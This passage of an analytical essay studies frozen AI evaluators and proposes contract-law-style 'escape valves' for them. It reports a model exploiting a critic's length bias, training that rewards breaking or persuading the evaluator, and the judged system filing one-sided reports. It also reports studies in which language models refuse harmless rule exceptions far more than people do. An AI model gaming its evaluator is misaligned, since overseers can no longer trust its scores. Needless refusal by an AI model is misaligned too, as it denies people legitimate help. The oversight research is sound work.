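where p_now and p_old are the probabilities that the current and original systems give that answer. If the current system is twice as likely to give one answer and three times as likely to give the other, the pair counts six times as much. In practice the researchers shrank the differences between weights a great deal, because the raw weights make the estimates erratic. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, since doing so after each update would have cost too much.

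In the main test, small language models wrote summaries and a larger reward model stood in for human judges. With standard training, the larger model rated one language model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time. That rose to 71.4 percent when the reward model used in training was retrained once, and to 73.6 percent when it was retrained twice. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three points.

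Retraining the evaluator produced only part of the improvement. Standard training penalises a system for moving far from its original version, which serves as a fixed reference point. The new method also moves that reference point forward at each stage. In a separate set of single runs, moving the reference point alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method raised it to 71.7 percent. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the system move further from its starting point, and the rest came from the retrained evaluator.

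### Stale advice and stale rubrics

Some evaluators write advice. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on four simulated tasks: online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching for evidence (DeepSearch). The agent attempts a task, a second model called the critic writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, and the agent tries again.

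In the ECHO method, the critic learns alongside the agent and receives a reward when the agent's second attempt scores higher than its first. Improvements near the top of the scale are rewarded more because they are harder to achieve. The critic's reward for raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 is more than five times its reward for raising one from 0.10 to 0.15.

The researchers then froze the critic and left everything else unchanged. An agent with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) ended with these scores:

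| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

The updated critic did better than the frozen one on every task, by 8.3 points on average. On the household and science tasks, the frozen critic was worse than having no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the updated critic again did better on every task, by 6 points on average, but the frozen critic was worse than having no critic only on the science task.

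The researchers think a frozen critic goes out of date because the agent's mistakes change as it learns. They collected failures from early, middle and late in training, had another model describe the cause of each, and found that the common causes shifted. Early mistakes tend to be coarse, so general hints help, while later ones are subtle and hard to locate. This fits the results on the shopping task, where the agent with the frozen critic did well early in training and fell behind later.

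However, the frozen critic seems to have been a copy of the base model with no training as a critic, so part of the gap may come from its lack of training rather than its age. The experiment is evidence that a critic's advice goes out of date, but it did not test whether the scoring standard does, because the reward that scored the attempts stayed fixed in every version.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests the scoring standard. Its evaluator writes a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. A rubric whose only criteria are relevance and clarity can separate good answers from bad ones while the system is weak. Once every answer meets both criteria, they all score 1, and the scores can no longer guide training.

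The researchers trained a rubric-writing model on the original system's answers and used its rubrics to improve that system. They then either kept the rubric writer frozen or retrained it on the improved system's answers. After that, the system improved more with the retrained rubric writer than with the frozen one across four benchmarks of open-ended answers.

Even this design keeps part of the standard fixed. The rubric writer is rewarded for criteria that divide the current answers, but a criterion and its exact opposite divide them equally well, so this reward alone cannot ensure that better answers score higher. The researchers therefore also check the rubrics against a fixed set of answers already ranked by quality. The evaluator's average accuracy fell from 58.1 to 56.9 percent without the fixed answers, and to 52.7 percent without the reward for dividing current answers.

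### Where freezing did little harm, or helped

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, found much less decay in another kind of critic, whose score approximates the probability that an attempt at a maths problem will succeed. They trained it on about 563,000 attempts that a program had checked, froze it, and used it as the only source of reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. An attempt earned the reward if its length-corrected score exceeded about 0.52.

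Over 300 training steps, the model's average accuracy on four tests rose from 40.0 to 41.1 percent. A model that trained on checked answers started at the same accuracy and reached 41.8 percent.

In the runs that trained normally, the chance that the critic scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one showed no significant trend over about 310 steps. But the pass mark that best separated correct from incorrect attempts moved between 0.33 and 0.64. Suppose a correct attempt scores 0.60 and an incorrect one scores 0.45, so a pass mark of 0.52 separates them. If the scores later rise to 0.75 and 0.58 and the pass mark stays the same, the order is still right but the incorrect attempt now passes. Something similar happened in training. At the start, the share of attempts that passed was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct, but by step 300 it was about five points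 above.

This was a fairly easy test for the critic. The model improved by only about a point, so its attempts may have stayed close to the critic's training data. The ranking measure also pooled attempts at different problems, so a critic could do well on it partly by recognising which problems were hard.

The same researchers found worse results when the model's attempts moved further from that data. In one run, they used the critic's score directly as the reward, without a pass mark, and the model exploited the critic's remaining length bias. The share of attempts it finished fell from 36 to 2 percent, and the critic's ranking became significantly less accurate. In another run, they cut attempts off so early that fewer than 1 percent finished. The model's success rate on its training problems rose from 5.5 to 19.3 percent, but its accuracy on separate test problems, where it had room to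 finish, fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) reports a case where freezing helped. Reward shaping adds an extra term to the ordinary reward to guide learning. In Chu's method, a small network calculates that term from the output of an encoder, which turns the prompt and answer into lists of numbers. The trained system won 90.8 percent of comparisons on a chatbot benchmark when the encoder was a frozen copy of the original model, and 87.1 percent when the encoder was the model being trained.

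The small network had been trained on the original encoder's numbers and stayed fixed while the numbers for the same text changed, so the evolving encoder was not a better-informed judge. This is like switching a ruler from inches to centimetres without telling the person who reads it. The arrangement also lets the system being judged alter part of its own evaluator, which freezing is supposed to prevent. Chu's comparison takes up only one paragraph and covers one model.

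These findings are compatible because the researchers froze different parts and measured different things. ECHO measured whether advice still helped an agent whose mistakes had changed. The maths study measured whether a critic could still rank attempts when the definition of a correct answer never changed. Chu measured the effect of keeping an evaluator's inputs stable. A developer could, without contradiction, freeze the encoder, trust the ranking for a while, reset the pass mark and retrain the critic that gives advice.

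None of these experiments involved a change in the facts or the law. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against extending such results to other kinds of change, because the best learning method in their tests depended on which part of the environment changed. A developer therefore cannot infer how an evaluator will handle a new statute from a maths critic that lasts 310 steps.

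### When the facts change

AI judges that mark factual answers often receive a reference answer for comparison. When a fact changes, a developer could update the reference without changing the judge, but this works only if the judge follows the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the reference answers in four sets of questions with answers that contradicted the judges' knowledge. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann. Thirteen judges then marked answers, half of which matched the reference, so guessing would be right half the time.

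Many judges did badly, mostly because they rejected answers that matched the new reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 77.1 percent when the replacement references were plausible, and from 98.5 to 49.8 percent when the researchers drew them at random from answers of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than three percentage points.

The judges' own knowledge appears to cause the loss, because it almost disappeared when the replacement matched what a judge already took to be true. Firmer instructions to follow the reference only partly helped GPT-4o. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its losses on plausible replacements but often increased them on random ones.

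AI judges were more willing to accept a new reference answer for fast-changing facts than for stable ones, perhaps because their knowledge of fast-changing facts is weaker. If so, the risk of error is greatest for facts that stay the same for decades and then change, such as the name of the British monarch.

This evidence is indirect because the replacement answers were false. A judge that sticks to the original answer is not following its instructions, but it is factually correct, and it might accept a new answer more readily if that answer were true.

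*Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar bias in GPT-4o, based on only 50 examples. It also suggests that the bias may be worse in stronger models, because conflicting information sharply reduced GPT-5.2's performance on another task. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence than the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge, which found little bias.

*RealFactBench* (2025) comes closer to the problem because it uses real claims from different dates. AI models were markedly worse at checking claims from 2025 than claims from before 2024, which their training was more likely to cover. But the recent claims may have been harder for other reasons, and the models may have accepted false claims as well as rejected true ones. In one example, web search helped a model refute a claim. However, an evaluator that searches the live web is only partly frozen, since its verdict can change with the search results.

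### When the rules change

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied changing rules using 48 internet technical standards that were later replaced. An LLM judge reviewed an answer that cited one standard as the right one on a given date. The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards and, in some versions, a line from a record of replacements.

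With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so that the record listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The judges caught this many of the 24:

| Judge | Texts only | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
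| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges did worse with an incomplete record than with no record, even though they could still see both texts. Gemini caught only six replaced standards when it was told, truthfully, that the record showed no replacement. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, up from none.

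The judges in Lee's experiments often relied on their own knowledge over the reference they received, while these judges relied on the record over the documents in front of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that how far a model follows such information depends on the task and the information's form. A developer therefore cannot assume that a frozen judge will correctly apply an updated list of rules.

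A judge might also make the opposite mistake and reject an answer because it follows the new rule, but this hardly happened. In any version of the test, a judge called the new standard outdated or not yet published in at most one of 48 correct answers. The judges raised other objections to many of these answers (10 to 22 of the 48 when they had only the texts), though the question format may have prompted some of these objections. Every judge could see the new standard, so the test does not show what a judge would do if it knew only the old rule.

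Evidence about law is thinner. Shah and colleagues also tried their method on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but the answer key failed their quality checks and they drew no conclusions from it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a model asked in 2026 whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs abortion restrictions in the United States. The model says yes, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. An AI evaluator with the same outdated knowledge might mark the correct answer wrong, but the example is an illustration and concerns a model answering questions rather than evaluating answers.

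The reference answers can go out of date too. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) discusses a benchmark of 4,886 law exam questions from 2016 to 2023, in which AI judges mark answers using reference answers. The benchmark's creators noticed that some of these references may no longer be correct. A judge that followed an outdated reference would penalise a student or model for an answer that is correct under current law.

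None of these studies measured how often an AI evaluator rejects answers that apply a real change in the law made after the evaluator's training ended. Testing a change in accepted norms would be even harder, because there is usually no official record of when a norm changed or what replaced it.

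## What an escape valve for a frozen evaluator would contain

An escape valve is a procedure, fixed when the evaluator is frozen, for suspending, overriding or replacing its standard when circumstances change. Without one, a developer whose frozen evaluator has gone out of date can either keep enforcing a standard that no longer fits or replace it at will and lose the protection that freezing gave. Contract drafters have several ways to write procedures like this.

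### Deciding later, within limits set now

The parties leave some binding decisions until later, when they will know more, but agree now on the standards that will limit those decisions. O'Keefe calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission". The limits matter because courts will not enforce an agreement that leaves the parties' duties too uncertain. He describes five legal tools that work this way.

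The simplest escape valve is an option. For example, a landowner offers to sell for $5,000 and accepts $100 to keep the offer open for thirty days. The buyer can use that time to learn more, but can only accept or reject the fixed terms. The impossibility doctrines, in which O'Keefe includes frustration, resemble an option supplied by the law, since a party may refuse to perform if a judge later finds that the conditions for relief exist.

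Parties can also write a loose standard, such as "best efforts", whose meaning depends on the circumstances. A court then needs some way to judge whether the standard was met. One American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because the publishing trade had its own standards. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because nothing showed how much effort was enough.

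The remaining tools are renegotiation and a decision by an outsider, such as an expert or an arbitrator. The parties can agree in advance to limit the result of a renegotiation. For example, a 1994 model agreement for exploration and production in Qatar required any new terms to maintain the "economic equilibrium" of the original.

One reader objected that making agreements easier to change would make it easier for a group that advanced AI had made far more powerful to escape its earlier promises. O'Keefe replied that his tools settle what an agreement requires and do not change it. He accepted that a powerful party might exploit flexibility and that this danger would sometimes outweigh the benefits. He thought flexibility worthwhile where a rigid term rests on an assumption unlikely to last and the parties have a strong enough procedure for settling the term's meaning later.

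The distinction between settling and changing a term gives little protection, because a party that controls how a term is settled has much the same power as one that can change it. The rest of the reply is more useful, since a developer can ask whether each part of an evaluator rests on an assumption that will probably fail. O'Keefe also suggests penalizing the stronger party heavily if renegotiation fails. Here the stronger party is the developer, because it controls the evaluator, and halting training until the problem is resolved would impose a similar penalty.

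### Recorded assumptions and a high threshold

An escape valve built from these tools would be an inference from contract and treaty law, not an established practice among AI developers. When freezing the evaluator, the developer would start by listing the assumptions the evaluator rests on, with a test for each. A dated list, written before anyone knows who will benefit from a change, would prevent much of the arguing that occurs in contract disputes over what both sides took for granted.

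One assumption might be that the official register of approved medicines has not changed, which anyone can check. Another might be that the judged system's answers still resemble the ones the evaluator was built on, which the developer can test by comparing the two sets. Changes in accepted norms are harder to detect. The best available test may be for people to mark a random sample of answers without seeing the evaluator's scores, and for the developer to track how often the two disagree.

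The list will miss something, so the valve also needs a general clause. Force majeure clauses often name fires and strikes and then add any other cause beyond the party's control. An evaluator's clause could cover any change that brings human agreement with the evaluator below a stated level. That can be measured, whereas "any significant change of circumstances" would be as vague as the author's and publisher's "best efforts".

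A failed assumption should open the valve only if it has also made the evaluator's verdicts substantially worse, just as a closed port does not excuse a seller who had nothing to ship. Suppose reviewers agreed with 90 percent of verdicts at the time of freezing and check 400 new ones each month. Even if nothing has changed, chance will typically move the monthly figure by about 1.5 percentage points. A threshold of 88 percent would therefore open the valve by accident in roughly one month out of ten. A threshold of 80 percent would almost never do so, but it would keep the valve shut even if the evaluator made nearly twice as many mistakes as at first.

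UNIDROIT abandoned its 50 percent guideline for hardship partly because one figure could not suit every economy. A developer has an easier task because it can choose a threshold for one evaluator and set it lower where mistakes are dangerous.

### What applies in the meantime

The valve also needs a rule for which standard applies between an alarm and the decision on it. The UNIDROIT hardship rules normally keep the old terms in force, while the ICC's force majeure clause suspends performance. O'Keefe describes another arrangement, common in construction, in which a standing panel of experts can issue a ruling that binds the parties until a later decision replaces it.

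Keeping the old standard is tolerable if the evaluator's mistakes are small and easy to reverse. Mistakes during training are worse because each update moves the system further towards whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards, so halting training is usually safer. If the public already uses the system, shutting it down may cut people off from a useful service. A stricter default, such as passing the affected questions to a person, would do less harm.

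The developer could write and freeze the stricter default at the start. It would then work like the landowner's option, because the only decision left would be whether to switch to it. The temporary standard should never be easier for the judged system to meet than the old one. If it were, anyone who wanted leniency could get it by raising an alarm and prolonging the dispute.

### Relief, its effect and its expiry

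If the claim succeeds, the lightest form of relief is an exception that overrides one verdict or a narrow class of verdicts. The developer should record the reasons for each exception, because a long series of unexplained exceptions would have the same effect as not freezing the evaluator. Suspension would suit a temporary problem, such as a fault in a database that the evaluator uses.

If the change is lasting, the developer should create a new frozen version of the evaluator, much as a judge adapts a contract. The developer would have to finish it before the conduct it will evaluate begins, and should change only what the failed assumption affected. In a check suggested by the Qatari clause, the developer could run both versions on cases the change does not affect and reject the new one if their verdicts differ.

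Relief should apply only to later conduct, as it did for the steel factory, whose earlier deliveries stayed at the old price. Price reviews in gas contracts often take effect from the date of the request, but a developer should not apply a new evaluator retroactively, because it would then be writing the standard after seeing the outputs. Training complicates this rule because the old scores have already shaped the system, and its habits will persist after the evaluator changes. Those scores can stand as a record of how the system performed under the old standard, but they are not evidence that it meets the new one. The developer would have to test the system again, and might have to return to an earlier copy of it.

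Finally, the evaluator needs an expiry date to catch changes that the tests miss. Nobody then has to say when a gradual change, like the labour shortage in *Davis Contractors*, became large enough to matter. If the developer does nothing by that date, the evaluator should lapse and the stricter default should take over, because automatic renewal would make the date meaningless. A replacement should keep the original date. Otherwise a developer could postpone the full review indefinitely by making small changes.

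### When training causes the change

The law bars relief for a party that caused the change itself, a rule that fits evaluators badly. The developer's own training often makes an evaluator out of date, so applying this rule unchanged would rule out relief in the most common valid case. The rule protects the other party to a contract, but here it would leave a faulty evaluator in place and hurt the people who rely on its scores.

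Removing the bar would create a different problem, because a developer could train a system until an inconvenient standard stopped working and then ask for an easier one. This could also happen without anyone planning it. If breaking the evaluator regularly led to higher scores, training would reward the system for breaking it.

One way to narrow the bar is to borrow from the law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention excludes only changes that result from a state's own breach, and under the American rules relief depends on whether the party was at fault. Under a similar rule, ordinary training would not count against a developer, but training that deliberately exploited a known flaw would. Deliberate exploitation would be hard to prove, because the developer holds most of the evidence about what it knew. A system can also learn to exploit a flaw that nobody has noticed.

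A better rule would make relief depend on who gains from it. The legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger's list of duties in renegotiation, which O'Keefe reproduces, includes a "no profit-no loss" principle against unfair advantage to either side. Lord Justice Dillon had a similar concern about the carrier that negotiated extra fees for its surviving barge. Under this rule, a developer that caused the change could get a new standard only if that standard did not favour its own system.

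The developer could test this by scoring a sample of stored outputs with both versions, without changing the official scores. If the new version gives lower scores, there is little reason to refuse the change, because the developer is asking for a harder test of its own system. If it gives higher scores, the developer must wait for the expiry date. The bar would not apply to outside changes such as a new statute, since a system that correctly follows the statute should benefit when the evaluator is updated to reflect it.

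This test can miss some gains. A stricter standard might hurt a competitor more than the developer, or help the developer advertise its system as safe. The average score might also fall while one kind of output scores higher, and training would then produce more of that kind. Armstrong and colleagues' chess program gained in a similar way by swapping its rewards. The developer should compare each kind of output separately, and train a test copy of the system on the new version before adopting it.

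The rule would also refuse some good claims. Training might teach a system a better method that the old evaluator marks as wrong, and correcting the evaluator would raise the system's scores. The expiry date limits how long the developer has to wait. Refusing these claims seems acceptable, because a bar based on causation would block both these corrections and stricter ones.

### Interpreting fixed principles flexibly

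A developer might need the valve less often if the evaluator applied broad principles whose meaning could adapt to new cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who also apply old words to situations nobody foresaw. It draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that lawmakers know too little about future facts and are unsure of their own aims. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, people need examples to work out what counts as a vehicle.

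Caputo's main model is Ronald Dworkin's theory of judging. A judge considers several readings of the law, discards those that do not fit past decisions, and chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. One of Dworkin's examples is courtesy, which a man may show by taking off his hat. The custom can change while the value behind it stays the same. An evaluator with a fixed principle of courtesy could follow a change in manners without a new version.

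Caputo would apply this to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses written principles to give feedback on outputs. A few higher principles would guide the interpretation of the others. People would also decide sample cases, and their decisions would serve as precedents.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that general principles leave judges too free. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by reasoning from the public welfare. Sunstein prefers to reason by analogy from decided cases, though he later accepted that a judge needs some theory to choose between analogies.

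His objection is serious for a frozen evaluator. A principle broad enough to survive any change leaves most of the decision to the interpreter, and the standard can then change without meeting a threshold or leaving a dated record. Freezing the interpreter limits that freedom, but a frozen interpreter will not learn that manners have changed. New precedents could supply that information, provided that people choose the cases. If the cases came from the judged system's outputs, that system could influence the standard. Caputo also warns that when one model oversees another, people see less of the process and developers have two models to align. Flexible principles could reduce the number of new versions, mainly when norms change, but they would not replace the escape valve.

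### Tying the evaluator to the law

A developer could instead freeze a reference to the law and let the law's content change. The evaluator would judge an answer about medicines by the regulations in force when it was given, which an ordinary developer could not rewrite after seeing a bad score. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legal target updates "automatically" when legislatures amend it or courts reinterpret it. In a democracy these procedures are supposed to be public and accountable, whereas companies write most of the standards for AI systems themselves.

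The law covers only part of what an evaluator has to judge, and Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with it as a minimum. Law also tends to respond late to new technology. An automatic link would import unjust laws along with good ones, and they argue that a well-designed system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They suggest international human rights as one possible safeguard. They also worry that AI systems will help write and interpret the law, and so could shape the rules that govern them. Freezing the evaluator was supposed to prevent that influence.

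A reference to current law helps only if the evaluator knows what the current law is. Kolt and colleagues accept that developers will have to keep updating both the legal materials and the tests of compliance. They suggest databases for each jurisdiction that a system can consult as it works. But a database with gaps might be worse than none, just as an incomplete record was worse than no record for the AI judges that checked internet standards. The link to law is the best answer to legal change if someone maintains the database well, but it doesn't address changes caused by training.

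### The Data Act's stop requirement

European law already requires a kind of escape valve for some automated agreements. Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act applies to smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) that execute data-sharing agreements. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it requires a way to end or interrupt the program safely, as well as strong access controls, an archive of the code and transactions, and consistency with the underlying agreement.

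The requirement may not last. The European Commission proposed removing it in a package of amendments that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, also supports removal, citing the lack of clear definitions and common standards and the possibility that a stop mechanism cannot work on blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The regulation also needs the European Parliament's agreement, so Article 36 was still in force in late October 2026.

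Article 36 does not cover AI evaluators. The parties to a smart contract may be unable to stop it, but a developer can switch off its own evaluator at any time. An escape valve for an evaluator therefore mainly has to restrict the developer's power to stop it. The archive requirement in Article 36 is still worth copying, because nobody can compare two versions of an evaluator if the developer has deleted the first.

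### An invented example

In this invented example, a company trains a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines, and an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The company freezes the judge on 1 January 2027, with an expiry date of 31 December.

It records two assumptions. The first is that the national register of approved medicines has not changed. The valve opens if the judge rewards an answer that recommends even one banned medicine. The second is that pharmacists, who check 400 answers a month, agree with about 90 percent of the judge's verdicts. The valve opens if agreement falls below 80 percent for two months in a row. The company also freezes a stricter default, under which the chatbot passes affected questions to a pharmacist.

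In March the regulator bans a painkiller, but the judge still gives high scores to answers that recommend it. The change came from outside, so it does not matter whether the chatbot's scores rise or fall. Pharmacists take over questions about the painkiller for a day while the company prepares a single exception. From then on, any answer that recommends the drug scores zero, but earlier scores do not change.

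By summer, training has taught the chatbot to write long, reassuring answers that the judge likes and the pharmacists do not. Agreement falls to 76 percent in May and 73 percent in June. The company halts training and sends questions about doses and side effects to pharmacists. Its own training caused the change, so it can have a new version only if its chatbot does not gain. It scores a sample of stored answers with the old judge and a draft replacement:

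| Kind of answer | Share of sample | Old judge | First draft | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 40% | 8.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Side effects | 40% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| General advice | 20% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

The first draft lowers the average but fails the test because it raises the score for general advice. A chatbot that learned to answer every question with general advice could score 9.5, more than it did under the old judge. The company corrects the draft so that general advice scores low when a patient has asked about a dose. A test copy of the chatbot trained on the corrected draft does not learn to avoid such questions.

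The company freezes the new version on 1 August and keeps the exception for the painkiller. The new version judges only later answers and still expires on 31 December. The chatbot has to pass a new test before it can handle questions about doses and side effects again.

In October the company asks for another change. The chatbot now writes much shorter answers, which the pharmacists like and the judge marks down. Agreement has been below 80 percent for two months, so the claim meets the threshold. But the company's training caused the change again, and the proposed version would raise the chatbot's average from 7.1 to 8.0. The company can suspend the judge and stop training, since neither step raises a score. It cannot adopt the more generous version until the end of December. If the pharmacists are right about the shorter answers, the rule delays a real improvement by more than two months.

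## Who should be allowed to trigger the valve

In the medicines example, pharmacists checked the AI judge's verdicts, but the company decided to open the valve and wrote the new standard itself. Raising an alarm, deciding whether it is justified and writing the replacement are separate powers. A developer that holds all three can change a frozen standard almost as easily as an unfrozen one. Contract and treaty law rarely leave all three with the party that wants relief.

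### How the law divides the powers

| Rule | Who makes the claim | Who decides | Who writes new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration in English law | Either party | A court | Nobody, because the contract ends |
| Hardship under the UNIDROIT Principles | The burdened party | The parties if they agree, otherwise a court | The parties if they agree, otherwise a court |
| Fundamental change in treaty law | The state that wants to leave | The other states, by objecting or not, with advice from conciliators | Only the states themselves, in a new agreement |
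| Price review in a gas contract | Either party | The parties if they agree, otherwise arbitrators | The same people, for the price only |
| ICC hardship clause, option 3A | The burdened party | The same party, which a court may later overrule | The parties, if the talks succeed |

The party asking for relief usually knows the most about its own difficulty and has the most to gain, so the law lets it make the claim but normally has someone else decide it. Where the terms can be changed, the parties get the first chance to write new ones because they understand their business better than a judge does.

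This division is weaker when the claimant can act before anyone rules on the claim. The shipowner MUR stopped providing ships in April 2018 based on its own notice, and the UK Supreme Court did not settle the dispute until 2024. A seller that diverts a cargo under a doubtful force majeure notice also relies on the delay before a ruling.

A developer is in an even stronger position because it can replace its evaluator the same day, and the people who rely on the scores often have no contract to sue under. It therefore has to build any division of powers into the valve when it freezes the evaluator. The candidates for triggering the valve differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how fast they can act and how easily others can manipulate them.

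### The judged system

A judged system may be the first to come across its evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the medicines chatbot can look up the national register. On the day the regulator bans the painkiller, the chatbot stops recommending it, and the AI judge marks its answers down. The chatbot could report the conflict to the pharmacists, who might otherwise need weeks of sampling to find it.

The model's reports would probably be one-sided, though, because training favours whatever raises its scores. It could score higher by reporting a correct answer that the judge marked down, but it would score lower if it reported that the judge overrates long, reassuring answers. The pharmacists could learn something from a report, but they could not treat silence as a sign that the judge was working.

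A system can also file many reports. If reviewers wrongly accept 1 percent of baseless ones, a thousand baseless reports will produce about ten unjustified exceptions. Even an accurate report influences the standard slightly, because it directs the reviewers' attention. The developer can limit these effects by capping the number of reports and mixing the reported cases with randomly chosen ones, without telling reviewers which are which. With those limits, the system can safely report cases, but it should not decide whether to grant an exception.

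Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, already does something similar. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. Claude has no vote on the outcome. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it.

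### The evaluator itself

An evaluator processes every output it scores, so it could trigger the valve faster than any person. To be a useful trigger, it would have to recognise when applying a rule no longer makes sense. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested a related ability by comparing how 303 people in the United States and 13 language models responded to requests that broke a rule.

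The researchers wrote ten scenarios, each with six versions that broke the rule by different amounts. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and asks the shopper to pay no more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 percent of the people bought it, while the models almost always refused. People also considered the size of the breach. In another scenario, 90.6 percent refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, but 59.6 percent approved one 0.01 miles outside.

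OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

The scenario closest to a change of circumstances involved a company that accepts returned shirts only in their original condition and a customer whose shirt had arrived torn. The policy is based on the assumption that shirts arrive undamaged. When that assumption failed, 72.7 percent of people processed the return, but the models refused in the great majority of cases.

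Asking the models to reason about ethics hardly helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider only consequences, it still refused to spend the extra cent, on the ground that the friend might be upset. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and the human one only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Further training on people's answers worked better:

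| Average gap from human refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o improved more with 50 explanations per scenario than with 303 plain answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. But Gemini did slightly better with the plain answers, so only one of the two models they trained supports that conclusion.

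All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) describes a later test, but again on GPT-4o. Khan prompted the model to identify the purpose of a request and then decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline. The model gave the intended answer in 19 of 20 scenarios, up from 16 with an ordinary prompt.

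Khan alone chose the intended answers, so the results depend on one person's judgment. In its one miss, the model refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had marked switching it off as correct, but afterwards praised the refusal as the safer choice. Neither study shows how current models handle exceptions. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted replacement reference answers far more readily than GPT-4o, so newer judges may also be less rigid about exceptions.

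Letting the evaluator trigger the valve would be unsafe even if its judgment were better. An evaluator that can declare its own standard obsolete is no longer frozen, and training would reward the judged system for outputs that persuade the evaluator to do so. The evaluator can flag a case as outside its standard and pass it to a person, provided that the flag does not raise the output's score.

### The developer

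A developer knows how it built the evaluator and can act within hours, but it has commercial reasons to prefer an easier standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates the problem, although it is not an AI evaluator. The policy governs Anthropic's own conduct, and Anthropic writes it, interprets it and can amend it.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. It separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations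 for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Another reason given in the policy is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

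This would probably fail in court as a claim of hardship. Anthropic recognised when it wrote the first version that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, which suggests that it accepted the risk. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that a situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". But nobody outside the company had a right to object, so Anthropic did not have to prove its case before changing the terms.

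In its favour, Anthropic published its reasons and acted before it reached the higher levels. It also declined to keep the old structure and define the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, because it considered that contrary to the policy's spirit.

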